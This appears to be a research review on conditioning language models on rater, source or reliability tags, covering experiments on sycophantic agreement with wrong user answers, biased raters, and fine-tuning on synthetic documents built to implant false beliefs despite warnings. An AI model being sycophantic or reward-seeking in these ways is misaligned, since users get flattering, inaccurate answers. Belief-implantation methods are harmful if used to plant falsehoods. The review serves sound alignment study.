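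A verdict tag can't separate a rater's bias from quality, because the verdict already contains the bias. If the crowdworkers in the running example decided which answers were "good", that tag would appear mostly on long answers, and a policy asked for good answers would write long ones. Verdicts also depend on luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes research showing that policies asked for very high rewards may "count on luck" by imitating gambles that happened to succeed. Similarly, an answer may have received top marks because its rater was generous.

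Both kinds of tag need good examples in the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) points out that a policy run under the highest reward label can learn what that label means only from conversations that received it.

### Asking for a rater better than any in training

In reinforcement learning, *Decision Transformer* (2021) labels each recorded action with the total reward that followed it, then gives the trained policy a target total. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, this worked even for targets above the best total in the data. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective does not determine how a policy responds to such targets.

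*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a simple case where a policy can fail when asked for a higher score than any in its data. A game has two steps, and the good move earns one point at each. The data contain one run with the good move first and the bad move second, and another with the order reversed, so both total one point. The developer asks the policy for two points. If the policy treats this unfamiliar request like the nearest one in its data, it imitates the runs that scored one, half of which open with the bad move. It then doesn't combine the good moves from the two runs, even though the data show which move is better at each step.

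Harris and colleagues hope that language models will do better because they understand what the tags say. Their method, evaluation-conditioned training, describes the evaluator in the prompt. It rests on the premises that developers can more easily describe their feedback accurately than make it accurate, and that capable models already know roughly what a better evaluator would want. Unlike inoculation prompting, the method doesn't require the developer to predict which bad behaviour will appear.

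The forum post *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* reported the first test. The researchers generated about 1,900 short news articles, each with one of four political slants: strong left, centre left, centre right or strong right. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on these articles. The first copy was trained without labels, the second with labels that described the evaluator as sharing the article's slant, and the third with labels that gave the evaluator a randomly chosen slant. They then prompted each copy to write articles on new topics. The prompts for the two labelled copies described the evaluator as "unbiased", a label that had never appeared in training.

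An AI grader scored the correctly labelled model's articles as 53.9% less biased than the unlabelled model's and 41.8% less biased than those of the model trained with shuffled labels. It failed 27% of the unlabelled model's articles on objectivity, 23% of the shuffled-label model's, and none of the correctly labelled model's. The bias scores imply that the shuffled-label model was about 21% less biased than the unlabelled one, although its training labels carried no information. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having any label in the prompt.

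Harris and colleagues later ran a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model. The training data were answers to political requests, again with four slants, and the grader judged whether the model treated mirrored requests from opposing sides the same way. The table's figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Even-handed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |
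| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |

Shuffled labels gave no benefit this time, which strengthens the case for correct labels. The grader and the model that wrote the training answers are both Claude models, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

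### The arithmetic test

The second experiment concerned sycophancy. A user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether it was correct. Half of the users' answers were wrong. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| Model disagrees | 0 | 1 |

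In training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, which the prompt gave as 33% to 100%. Training excluded lower levels, and the test used 0%. Over nine training runs for each method, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time with correct labels, 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. Its accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels, 51.5% without labels and 48.4% with shuffled labels.

The error rates appear to be shares of all answers, since the original model's 47.4% and its accuracy of 52.6% add up to 100%. With only half of the users' answers wrong, the original model must have agreed with nearly all of them. Correct labels therefore improved on the original model here, but not in the political tests.

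Six of the nine runs in this average learned to follow the label, and the other three stayed sycophantic. The researchers also had to tune this experiment heavily. It helped to write suggestibility as a percentage, put the label in bold, and adjust the learning rate and the size of the trained adapter. They also needed a large bonus for varied answers to stop the model from settling into a strategy that ignored the label. The news experiment needed little tuning. The researchers suggest that example articles give a clearer training signal than rewards do, and that a model already understands a phrase like "unbiased" better than a suggestibility score.

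The reward scheme also makes the unlabelled model easy to beat. The average value of s in training is 1, so a model that can't see s earns the same on average whether it always agrees with the user or always tells the truth. The unlabelled model had started out agreeing.

Moreover, training already rewarded honesty half the time, because whenever s was below 1 the model received more reward for correcting a wrong sum than for agreeing with it. The 0% label was new, but it called for the same behaviour as every label between 33% and 67%. If a developer had discarded the more suggestible half of the evaluators and trained without labels, the rewards would have favoured honesty throughout. The forum post acknowledges that a task with only two possible answers is a poor way to show an advantage over training on the strongest evaluators alone.

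Harris and colleagues also chose which version of the model to keep by testing it in the held-out range, at s = 0.25, every 50 steps. A developer needs some trusted judgements to run that check.

### Is the policy extrapolating?

In the political experiments, the neutral position lies between the slants used in training. A commenter on the forum post objected that the model may therefore only have to interpolate: if the slants are numbered −2, −1, 1 and 2, an unbiased article is 0. The researchers replied that their model interpolates between left and right but extrapolates in the amount of bias, from 2 and 1 down to 0. They suggested that choosing labels that surround the target might even be good practice.

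That advice helps only when raters err in opposite directions. Most people who rate chatbots seem to like long answers and agreement, so there may be no group with the opposite preferences, as in the running example. A political test closer to this case would train a model only on left-wing articles, some strongly slanted and some mildly, and then ask it for unbiased ones.

Another difficulty is that the small Llama model already passed the objectivity test on 97.5% of articles before fine-tuning. The "unbiased" label never appeared in training, so fine-tuning may have changed the model less under that label than under the others. On this view, the method protects an existing ability from damage by biased data. In the larger test, it prevented just under half of the loss of even-handedness that unlabelled training caused.

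The researchers accept that the news model was recovering a lost ability. They say they deliberately exaggerated the problem to imitate a developer who has only slanted articles to train on. They also argue that any demonstration has to set aside good data to check the result. But in these tests, the developer would have had a more even-handed model without fine-tuning. A more useful test would use biased examples to teach the model something it couldn't do before, and measure whether it learned the skill without the bias.

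The commenter also asked for a model trained only on the least biased data, but neither version of the experiment includes one. In the news experiment, this model would be trained on just the centre-left and centre-right articles. If it showed the same reduction in bias, the labels would be unnecessary.

### Would the model believe the tag?

A model might also treat the label as a clue about which real evaluator is scoring it, instead of taking the description literally. If it has learned that evaluators always reward some agreement, it may interpret "suggestibility 0%" as the least suggestible evaluator from training. Harris and colleagues discuss this objection under the name "roll to disbelieve".

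They reply that a label can affect the model in both ways. The model is often uncertain how an evaluator will judge it, and any label that reduces this uncertainty already provides information. When the description doesn't match a familiar evaluator, the model should rely more on the meaning of the words. They remain uncertain and think the problem deserves more study.

Their reply gives a reason to expect an unfamiliar label to have some effect, but not its full effect. In the forum post, sycophancy fell almost to zero under strict labels, then rose slightly for labels around 0%. The researchers suspect that a label's effect weakens the further it is from those in training, but the same pattern would appear if the model didn't believe the label.

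A description of the raters' bias can also be wrong. The labels in both experiments were accurate because the researchers created the bias themselves. If a developer tells the model that a crowd is 50% suggestible when the true figure is 70%, the model learns the wrong scale, and asking it for 0% suggestibility would leave some of the bias in place.

### Controls for a convincing test

A tagged policy needs the same two controls as a tagged reward model: training on the mixed data without tags, and training on the trusted data alone, or on the least biased data if no source is trusted. Two more rule out simpler explanations for its success:

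- Training with shuffled tags shows whether the improvement depends on matching each tag to the right example. If it doesn't, the extra words in the prompt may be enough.
- Adding the tag only at test, to a model trained without tags, shows whether the developer could have got the same result by prompting.

| Work | No tags | Trusted data only | Shuffled tags | Tag only at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
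| Caswell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Korbak and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by filtering | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Introspective X Training* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Harris and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Arithmetic only |

No study in the table ran all four. The experiments that used the tag of a better source mostly compared tagging with training on trusted data alone, and tagging usually did better. Harris and colleagues make the most ambitious claim but did not run that comparison. Their arithmetic test did rule out prompting as an explanation, because the model trained without labels stayed sycophantic whatever label they gave it at test.

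A test of extrapolation also needs the original model as a reference and a bias that runs in only one direction. The commenter suggested replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary codes, which would show how much the model relies on its understanding of the words. With a code such as "evaluator 7", the developer can still ask for a source from the training data but can't describe a better one.

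## What happens when language models are pretrained with source labels?

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, mostly from the web. Researchers have tested source labels on far more pretraining data than feedback. The labels are easy to get because every web page has an address, but they name the publisher of a text rather than someone who judged it. Most of the experiments measure how fast a model learns or how well a label steers it, and few measure whether the model stops repeating a source's errors when the label changes.

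### Training on web addresses

The web contains both jokes about Apple's chief executive Tim Cook no longer cooking and serious biographies of him, and an ordinary model learns from both in the same way. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) give the model a way to tell them apart. Their method, MeCo, puts the web domain (such as en.wikipedia.org) before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. The model is trained to predict only the document, because training it to predict the label as well slightly lowered its scores.

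The table gives average scores on ten tests of knowledge and common sense. Each prompt included five solved examples before the question and no source label.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

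An ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model needed 240 billion tokens to score 56.7, so MeCo reached the same score with a third less data. Using a classifier to select better documents raised the ordinary model's score only to 56.0. MeCo's gain was also close to one point on two other collections of web text.

Gao and colleagues trained each model once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of one run on different data, and the average score varied by about 0.1. That estimate leaves out any variation from the first nine tenths of training, so the smallest model's gain of 0.2 is weak evidence of an improvement, and the gains of 0.6 are less certain than the estimate suggests.

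The labels didn't have to mean anything. The 1.6-billion-parameter model still scored 56.7 when the researchers replaced each domain with a random string, and 56.2 when they kept only the ending, such as "org". The model apparently benefits from knowing which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may learn which groups are worth learning from, or may better organise what it learns, but they did not test either explanation.

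Arbitrary rater IDs might therefore be enough for a model to learn how raters differ, but not enough for us to ask it to imitate a better rater than any in its training data.

### Why the last tenth of training has no labels

A model trained only on labelled documents does badly without labels. When Gao and colleagues labelled every document and skipped the final unlabelled phase, the average score without labels fell to 50.3, more than five points below ordinary training. Spreading the unlabelled tenth evenly through training gave 56.4, and saving it for the end gave 56.7. A final phase of 20% worked as well as one of 10%, while 30% was slightly worse.

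The unlabelled phase teaches the model to behave like the whole pool when it sees no label. That is fine for web text if the developer wants a general model, but with biased feedback it would bring back the crowd's preference for length.

The developer could instead use only untagged expert judgements in the final phase, so that a missing tag means "expert". Caswell and colleagues used a missing tag this way for translation, although they mixed tagged and untagged data throughout training. Alternatively, the developer could keep the expert tag on at deployment and not rely on untagged behaviour.

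Castillo and colleagues handle missing labels differently, by training their model to predict the next passage's labels as well as its text, so it can supply its own labels when the user provides none. This keeps the model usable, but it wouldn't remove a rater's bias. A policy that predicted its own rater would mostly predict "crowdworker", since crowdworkers supplied 90% of the labels, and the developer would still have to override that prediction.

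### The cost of relying on a label

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied what a model fails to learn when labels give it information it would otherwise have to infer from the text. Real web text has too many hidden properties for a clean test, so they generated artificial text from context-free grammars. Such a grammar builds a sequence by repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules. For example, S might become A B, after which A becomes 0 0 and B becomes 0 1, giving 0001.

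The researchers built their data in four steps:

1. Start each sequence from a single symbol and replace every symbol with two or three others, five times over. The result has between 32 and 243 symbols.
2. At each of the five levels, choose at random between two sets of replacement rules. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, which play the part of hidden sources.
3. Record the five choices as the sequence's labels.
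4. Show the model the labels for the first one, three or five levels on half of the training sequences. Hide all the labels on the other half.

They compared these models with one trained without labels, and tested them all without labels. In the main test, each model received the start of a sequence and completed it. The table shows how often the whole sequence was grammatical.

| Levels labelled in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
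|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

After 25 symbols, the models trained with one or three labels scored about six points higher than the model trained without any. After five symbols, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Full labels never gave a clear benefit, even with long prompts.

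Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same sum over sources that describes a tagged policy. Labels make it easier to learn how text from a known source continues, because the model can learn each grammar separately. But they give the model less practice at inferring the grammar from the text. The grammar is easy to identify from a long prompt, so the model benefits from what it learned about each one. When the prompt is short, the model has to rely on inferring the grammar from little text, which it never properly learned to do.

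A second test supports this account. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from each model's internal activations. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels, but they recovered some of the labels from the model trained without any. By 50 to 100 symbols, most of this difference had disappeared.

This explanation doesn't account for why all the models predicted the next symbol about equally well without labels. Even after only five symbols, the average loss was 0.8867 for training without labels and 0.8866 for training with all five labels. A model that can't identify the grammar should usually make worse predictions too. Whatever the reason, a developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed the problem.

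For feedback, the drawback of training with tags appears when the tag is missing. A short question contains few clues about who would judge the answer. A policy trained without tags has to use whatever clues there are, but a tagged policy may not have learned to do this, so removing its tag could leave it closer to the crowd's average behaviour. A developer who controls the prompt can avoid this by always supplying the tag. In the grammar study, the models trained with labels had a much lower loss when they also received labels in the test.

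The same weakness could help remove bias. A model that relies on the tag to identify the source is less likely to link the crowd's preference for length to other clues, such as typos in the prompt. In the grammar study, models relied on the labels even though half of their training sequences had none. Randomly dropping tags may therefore weaken their effect less than one would fear, at least when the text gives few clues.

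### Does the same thing happen with real text?

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, using full web addresses as labels. They left 10% of the documents unlabelled and spread these throughout training. The tests again used no labels.

With five solved examples in the prompt, the labelled model averaged 47.8 on nine tests, and an ordinary model averaged 46.7. The labelled model matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens. With no examples, the two models scored about the same (46.9 and 46.7). The gain with five examples fits the grammar study, since five examples give a lot of information about the kind of text that should follow. However, the harm from short prompts did not appear. Real questions may contain enough clues to prevent it, or leaving 10% of the training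 documents unlabelled may have prepared the model for prompts without labels.

The same researchers could not reproduce MeCo's results. Their version, with the unlabelled documents at the end, scored 46.7 with examples and 46.2 without, no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software could explain this. Web addresses seem to speed up training, but the evidence for saving the unlabelled text until the end is weak.

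They also tried strengthening a label's effect when the model generates text. The model scores each possible next token with the label and without it, and the developer exaggerates the difference:

score = unlabelled score + γ × (labelled score − unlabelled score).

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary labelled model, and a higher value strengthens the label's effect. Fan and colleagues used γ = 1.5 to steer the model's topics and formats.

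In principle, a developer could use this to do better than the best rater in the data without describing a better one. Suppose the experts in the running example also favor longer answers, adding 0.3 units per 100 words. They prefer A by 0.4 units, while the pool prefers B by 0.84. Applied to whole answers, γ = 1.5 gives −0.84 + 1.5 × 1.24 = 1.02, almost exactly the true difference in quality. But if the experts have no bias, the same γ gives 1.89, which overrates short answers. The right γ depends on how much of the crowd's bias the experts share, and the developer can't learn that from the labels. Nobody appears to have tried this on raters' biases.

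### Which labels help, and where should they go?

In that study, only web addresses sped up training, not quality scores or broad topic labels. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found that those labels were too coarse. A classifier had scored each page's educational value, and the researchers gave the model either the rounded score (3, 4 or 5) or a two-digit version. For topics, they used either 576 fixed categories or a free description written by a language model. They also tried putting the labels after the text. An ordinary model scored 46.7.

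| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Quality, rounded | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |

Detailed labels worked better before the text than after it. Models trained with web addresses or two-digit quality scores before the text matched the ordinary model's final result after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Models trained with the best labels after the text needed 80 billion. Combining the address with the quality score sped up early training but gave no lasting benefit.

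The failure of rounded quality scores seems to conflict with *Introspective X Training*, where labels from "low" to "high" improved results considerably. One possible reason is that the educational pages had already passed a quality filter, so the rounded scores only separated good pages from slightly better ones.

A model takes a label placed before the text as input but has to predict one placed after it. To do so, it must work out the source or quality of what it has just read. That can improve learning in general, but it is poorly suited to removing a rater's bias. A developer can't steer an answer with a label that comes after it, and the training would teach the model to recognise raters from their text, which makes it easier for their habits to influence its answers regardless of the tag.

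Labels before the text may also have some of this effect. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers to identify who wrote a newspaper article from a model's internal activations on up to the first 100 tokens of the article. The classifiers did better on models trained with web addresses than on the ordinary model. The grammar study found the opposite with very short prompts. Labels may make a model worse at recognising a source from a few words but better at recognising it from a paragraph, and most prompts and responses in preference data are closer to a paragraph in length.

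In the same study, models attended most to the "https://" at the start of the address, which is the same for nearly every page. Training with that part alone didn't help, but the domain and the rest of the address each did. High attention to a tag is therefore poor evidence that the tag affects what the model learns.

Source labels have also been used to train much larger models. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for each token. StepFun put a readable label before each training example, giving its content type, language, domain and source. It trained the model to predict these labels for the first 3.8 trillion of more than 17 trillion tokens. After that, StepFun kept the labels in the text but stopped training the model to predict them, reasoning that it had already learned to use them. StepFun doesn't compare the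 model with one trained without labels, so this is evidence that the method is practical at this size, but not that it helps.

### Choosing between competing answers

Raters with different biases judge the same response differently, so to use their tags, a model has to change its answer when only the tag changes. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this ability with facts that vary by country. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. A model may know both facts and still give the American answer to everyone.

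The researchers trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. They then wrote 1,700 pairs of questions that didn't mention the location, which they put in the prompt instead. The table shows how often changing the location moved the model's ranking of the answers in the right direction for both places.

| Training and test prompt | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
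|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels, no location in the prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Trained without labels, location in the prompt | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| Trained with labels, location in the prompt | 7.8% | 24.1% |

The top row has to be zero, because both prompts in a pair are identical without the location. Comparing the other two rows separates the effect of training with labels from the effect of prompting. Training with labels added 1.7 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger one. Most of the improvement came from stating the location in the prompt and from using a bigger model. Even the best model failed on about three quarters of the pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model once, so they can't rule out that some of the gain was luck.

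A developer should therefore try telling an ordinary model to "answer as an expert would" before training one with tags. This comparison matters more as models improve, because better models benefit more from the prompt alone. None of the models in the study had more than 3 billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the benefit of training with labels would keep growing in larger models.

The researchers also left one continent out of training at a time. The models then predicted text from that continent less well, and labels did not make up for the missing data. Similarly, an "expert" tag cannot make up for missing data on kinds of prompt that no expert has judged.

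Mukherjee and colleagues warn that careless use of location labels could reinforce stereotypes, because people in one country do not all have the same values. Rater tags carry the same risk.

### Do a source's errors stay with its label?

An answer that is right for Australia but not for the United States is not a mistake, so *MAPLE* does not test whether a model can learn from a source without adopting its mistakes. Some of MeCo's results come closer to testing this.

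Gao and colleagues tested a MeCo model on common-sense questions without giving it any solved examples. It scored 60.9% when the prompt carried the label of a trivia site, 53.6% with the label of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no label. The trivia label helped, but it may have done so by indicating that the text was a quiz. Solved examples also indicate this, and when the prompts included them, adding a suitable made-up web address raised the average score by only half a point.

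They also sampled 4,096 pieces of text and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Prompting with only the Wikipedia label made the text much less toxic, and the effect was stronger for MeCo than for an ordinary model given the same label. Wikipedia supplied only about one in 400 training documents, which is encouraging for developers whose trusted source is small, though that is still a very large number of documents. But because the prompt contained nothing else, the model could reduce toxicity by writing encyclopedia articles instead of arguments. The test therefore doesn't show that a label can remove a rater's bias, which would require the model to give a better answer to the same question.

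The most direct evidence is a benchmark that Gao and colleagues report without discussing it separately. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and measures whether models repeat those misconceptions. If training with labels helped a model attribute such errors to the sites that spread them, its score should rise. These are the scores without labels in the prompt:

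| Model size and training text | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |

MeCo did better on all three collections of text at one model size and worse at the other three sizes. The results did not consistently show that labels in training kept misconceptions out of unlabelled answers. We would expect this if the final phase of training teaches the model to answer as the whole web would. Adding a trusted label at test time is closer to how a developer would use a rater tag. With the invented address factcheckfun.com in the prompt, the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model scored 40.1 and the ordinary one scored 37.1. MeCo had already led by 3.3 points without the label, so the label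 gave it no extra advantage over the ordinary model.

Korbak and colleagues' tags had a much clearer effect on unwanted content, but they marked each sentence as good or bad. A web address only shows where a page came from, and most sites publish both true and false statements. A rater tag falls between the two. It doesn't identify which judgements are wrong, but if the rater's bias is strong and regular, it predicts the errors far better than a web address predicts misconceptions.

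Source labels can also create a bias. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that swapping the names of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets changed which news stories models selected, even though the stories themselves stayed the same. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that preference training can produce such a bias when one source repeatedly accompanies the preferred response. Reversing the pairing weakened an existing preference for Amazon's products, which models chose 53.7–62.7% of the time before and 17.7–25.3% afterwards.

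This is mainly a danger for tags that identify who wrote a response. The two responses in a pair can then have different tags, and a reward model can learn to score the tag instead of the answer. A tag that identifies who judged the pair is the same for both responses, so any effect of the tag alone on the score cancels out.

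## Do models learn to discount text marked as unreliable?

A developer who knows that some data is poor could label it as unreliable and hope that the model learns less from it. Two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on whether this works. In one, models learned less from statements with a tag that had previously appeared on false statements. In the other, models trained on documents with repeated warnings that the contents were false still repeated those contents as fact. Both used factual claims rather than raters' judgements. Researchers in this area say that a model "believes" a claim when it answers questions as though the claim were true.

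### Learning which tag to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) asked in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* whether a model can learn to trust one source more than another. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, also by Krasheninnikov, illustrates the question with a Wikipedia page saying that "bgn" means Charles Darwin and a 4chan post saying that "qwe" means Marie Curie. People who trust Wikipedia more than 4chan will be more willing to accept the first claim.

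The experiments used random strings in place of website names, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about a source. The researchers took 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced every name with a string such as "xyz". A definition linked a string to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra", and began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. They then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

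1. The model trained on definitions and on answered questions, as separate examples. Definitions with the first tag ("good" below) always named the person whom the answers described. Definitions with the second tag ("bad") always named someone else.
2. The model trained on definitions of new strings, with equal numbers under each tag and no questions or answers.

Nothing in the second stage showed that either tag was less reliable. The model still answered questions about the new strings more accurately if their definitions had carried the good tag. The researchers later named this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage had changed how much the model learned from examples in the second. The effect on ordinary questions was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It was much larger when they asked directly who a string stood for.

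The bad tag reduced learning but didn't prevent it. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on strings with false definitions than on strings with no definition, so it must have learned some of the false definitions.

The researchers also varied how often the good tag was right and the bad tag wrong. At 50%, the tags made no difference, and the effect grew as the tags became more reliable. At 95%, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. An "expert" tag that is nearly always right might similarly lead a model to accept the experts' few mistakes.

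Larger models showed a stronger effect, which became visible at about 1 billion parameters. Size matters partly because the task relies on general knowledge, such as knowing that Socrates did not live in the nineteenth century. On an artificial task about lists of numbers, a network with 19 million parameters (not counting its vocabulary) showed the effect after training from scratch. A small image classifier did too when it had at least 50 defined items to learn from, and the effect grew with more items.

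The effect also depended on batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the effect weakened as batches grew and almost vanished when every update used the whole dataset. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had expected this because of a theory that small batches favour solutions where different examples push the weights in similar directions. The first stage may leave the model in a state where learning a definition with the good tag also improves its answers about that string. Two of three measures of how well these updates line up supported this idea, while the third showed no effect or the reverse.

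Another possibility is that the model stores every definition but learns to retrieve only those with the good tag. After probing the models' internal activations, Krasheninnikov considers that explanation wrong or incomplete.

### Warnings that had almost no effect

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) used warnings in plain English in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that treated each claim as true. They added several sentences at the start and end of each document saying that the story was false. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a large Qwen model for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions.

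| How the model encountered the claim | Answers that treated it as true |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, read in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Training on documents with corrections | 39.9% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt. Training on the warnings hardly helped, even when they came before and after every sentence that mentioned a claim. Corrections, which said what had really happened, worked better, but less well for the more plausible claims.

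The researchers also tried four other qualifiers on a smaller model. Some documents said the story was fiction, and some said it had a 3% chance of being true. Others attributed it to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website, according to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. The model's belief in the story rose from 12% to over 97% with every qualifier. Of these qualifiers, attribution to an unreliable source is the most similar to a rater tag.

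Putting the denial inside the sentence did work. For two of the claims, the researchers wrote new documents with statements like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." Belief fell to 0% for one claim and to 7% for the other, which was that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied that claim when asked open questions but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a gap. A developer with biased labels can't easily do the same without knowing which labels are wrong.

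Feedback teaches behaviour more than facts, and warnings can also fail to stop models from learning behaviour. The researchers trained models on conversations in which an assistant misbehaved, with a warning at the top that the model should not respond like this. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model misbehaved about as much as one trained on the same conversations without the warning, especially on questions similar to those in training. This did not happen with every model, and the result seems to conflict with the partial success of inoculation prompting.

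Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that disclaimers do little to stop models from believing false documents they are trained on. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that began with a disclaimer that someone had inserted them to make models believe something false. The disclaimer weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. The model could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy when asked directly.

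That pattern is discouraging for feedback, because most rater bias is subtle. Calling an answer with two unnecessary paragraphs good is much more plausible than calling Ed Sheeran an Olympic sprinter.

### Do models weigh sources well when they read them?

The model behind the 15.3% figure handled reliability well when its prompt said that a story was false. Models do much worse when the prompt only names a source or says how reliable it is.

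*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models changed their answers after being shown a source's claim. The changes barely correlated with the source's reliability (0.03) and only slightly more with its popularity (0.07). This was partly because the models rated the sources inaccurately. When the researchers first asked the models to rate each source's reliability, the changes had a correlation of 0.46 with those ratings but only 0.09 with actual reliability. Larger and newer models were better at recognising true claims but no better at weighing sources.

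Giving the reliability as a number doesn't solve this. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two models which answer a predictor had chosen on a multiple-choice question and how often the predictor was right. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer even when its accuracy was 25%, which is no better than chance, or 0%, which meant the answer was certain to be wrong.

Models also differ a lot in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted a misleading source's answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when the prompt described it as 90% reliable. GPT-5.4 barely responded to the stated reliability.

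A tag such as "this rater is 30% reliable" therefore depends on a skill many models lack. This may be one reason Harris and colleagues had to tune their experiment with suggestibility percentages so heavily.

### Why did the random tags work better than the warnings?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether training on documents that contain warnings forces a model to believe the documents' claims. They trained a model on documents saying that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, with warnings throughout, and on 150 questions with answers that denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to deny the claim and still predicted unseen documents exactly as well as a model trained without the questions. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model quickly came to believe the claim again.

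So a model can fit the documents whether it believes or disbelieves their claims, much as different splits between bias and quality can fit the same ratings, but ordinary training moves it towards belief. Mayne and colleagues call this tendency an inductive bias and leave its origin to future work.

The training loss may explain why the warnings did so little to counteract this drift, although nobody has tested this directly. All the documents about a claim carried warnings, but the text between the warnings was the same as it would have been without them, so taking the warnings seriously did not help the model predict it. By contrast, in the first stage of the experiment with random tags, the tag showed whether a definition would help with the training questions, so the model could lower its loss by using the tag.

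A short, unpublished test by Mayne and colleagues supports this account. They put a paragraph describing the claim before each document and left that paragraph out of the loss. The model still trained on the entire document, but it did not come to believe the claim. Presumably it could use the paragraph to predict the document without storing the claim in its weights.

Slocum and colleagues got a similar result with chat conversations. The system prompt listed the false facts, said they were false and told the model to pretend they were true. After training, the model did not believe the facts without the prompt. The researchers think it treated the conversations as role-play, so the training did not affect its ordinary answers. The result could also be explained by the presence of the facts in the prompt. Neither explanation is complete, because a similar preamble was less effective on documents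 than on chats.

Another difference is how many examples taught the model what the tag meant. Mayne and colleagues trained each model on a single claim, whereas the models with random tags saw thousands of definitions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured the effect of training on more examples. To make a model believe any fact placed inside a special tag, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed in the tag before it. When they put new facts in the tag, the original model acted on them without citing the prompt in 9% of cases. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

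Their tag makes the model believe, rather than doubt, the fact inside it, and that fact helps the model predict the document. The result still shows that a tag can acquire a general meaning from many varied examples. The learning rate had to be low, because at higher rates the model began to believe the training facts even without the tag.

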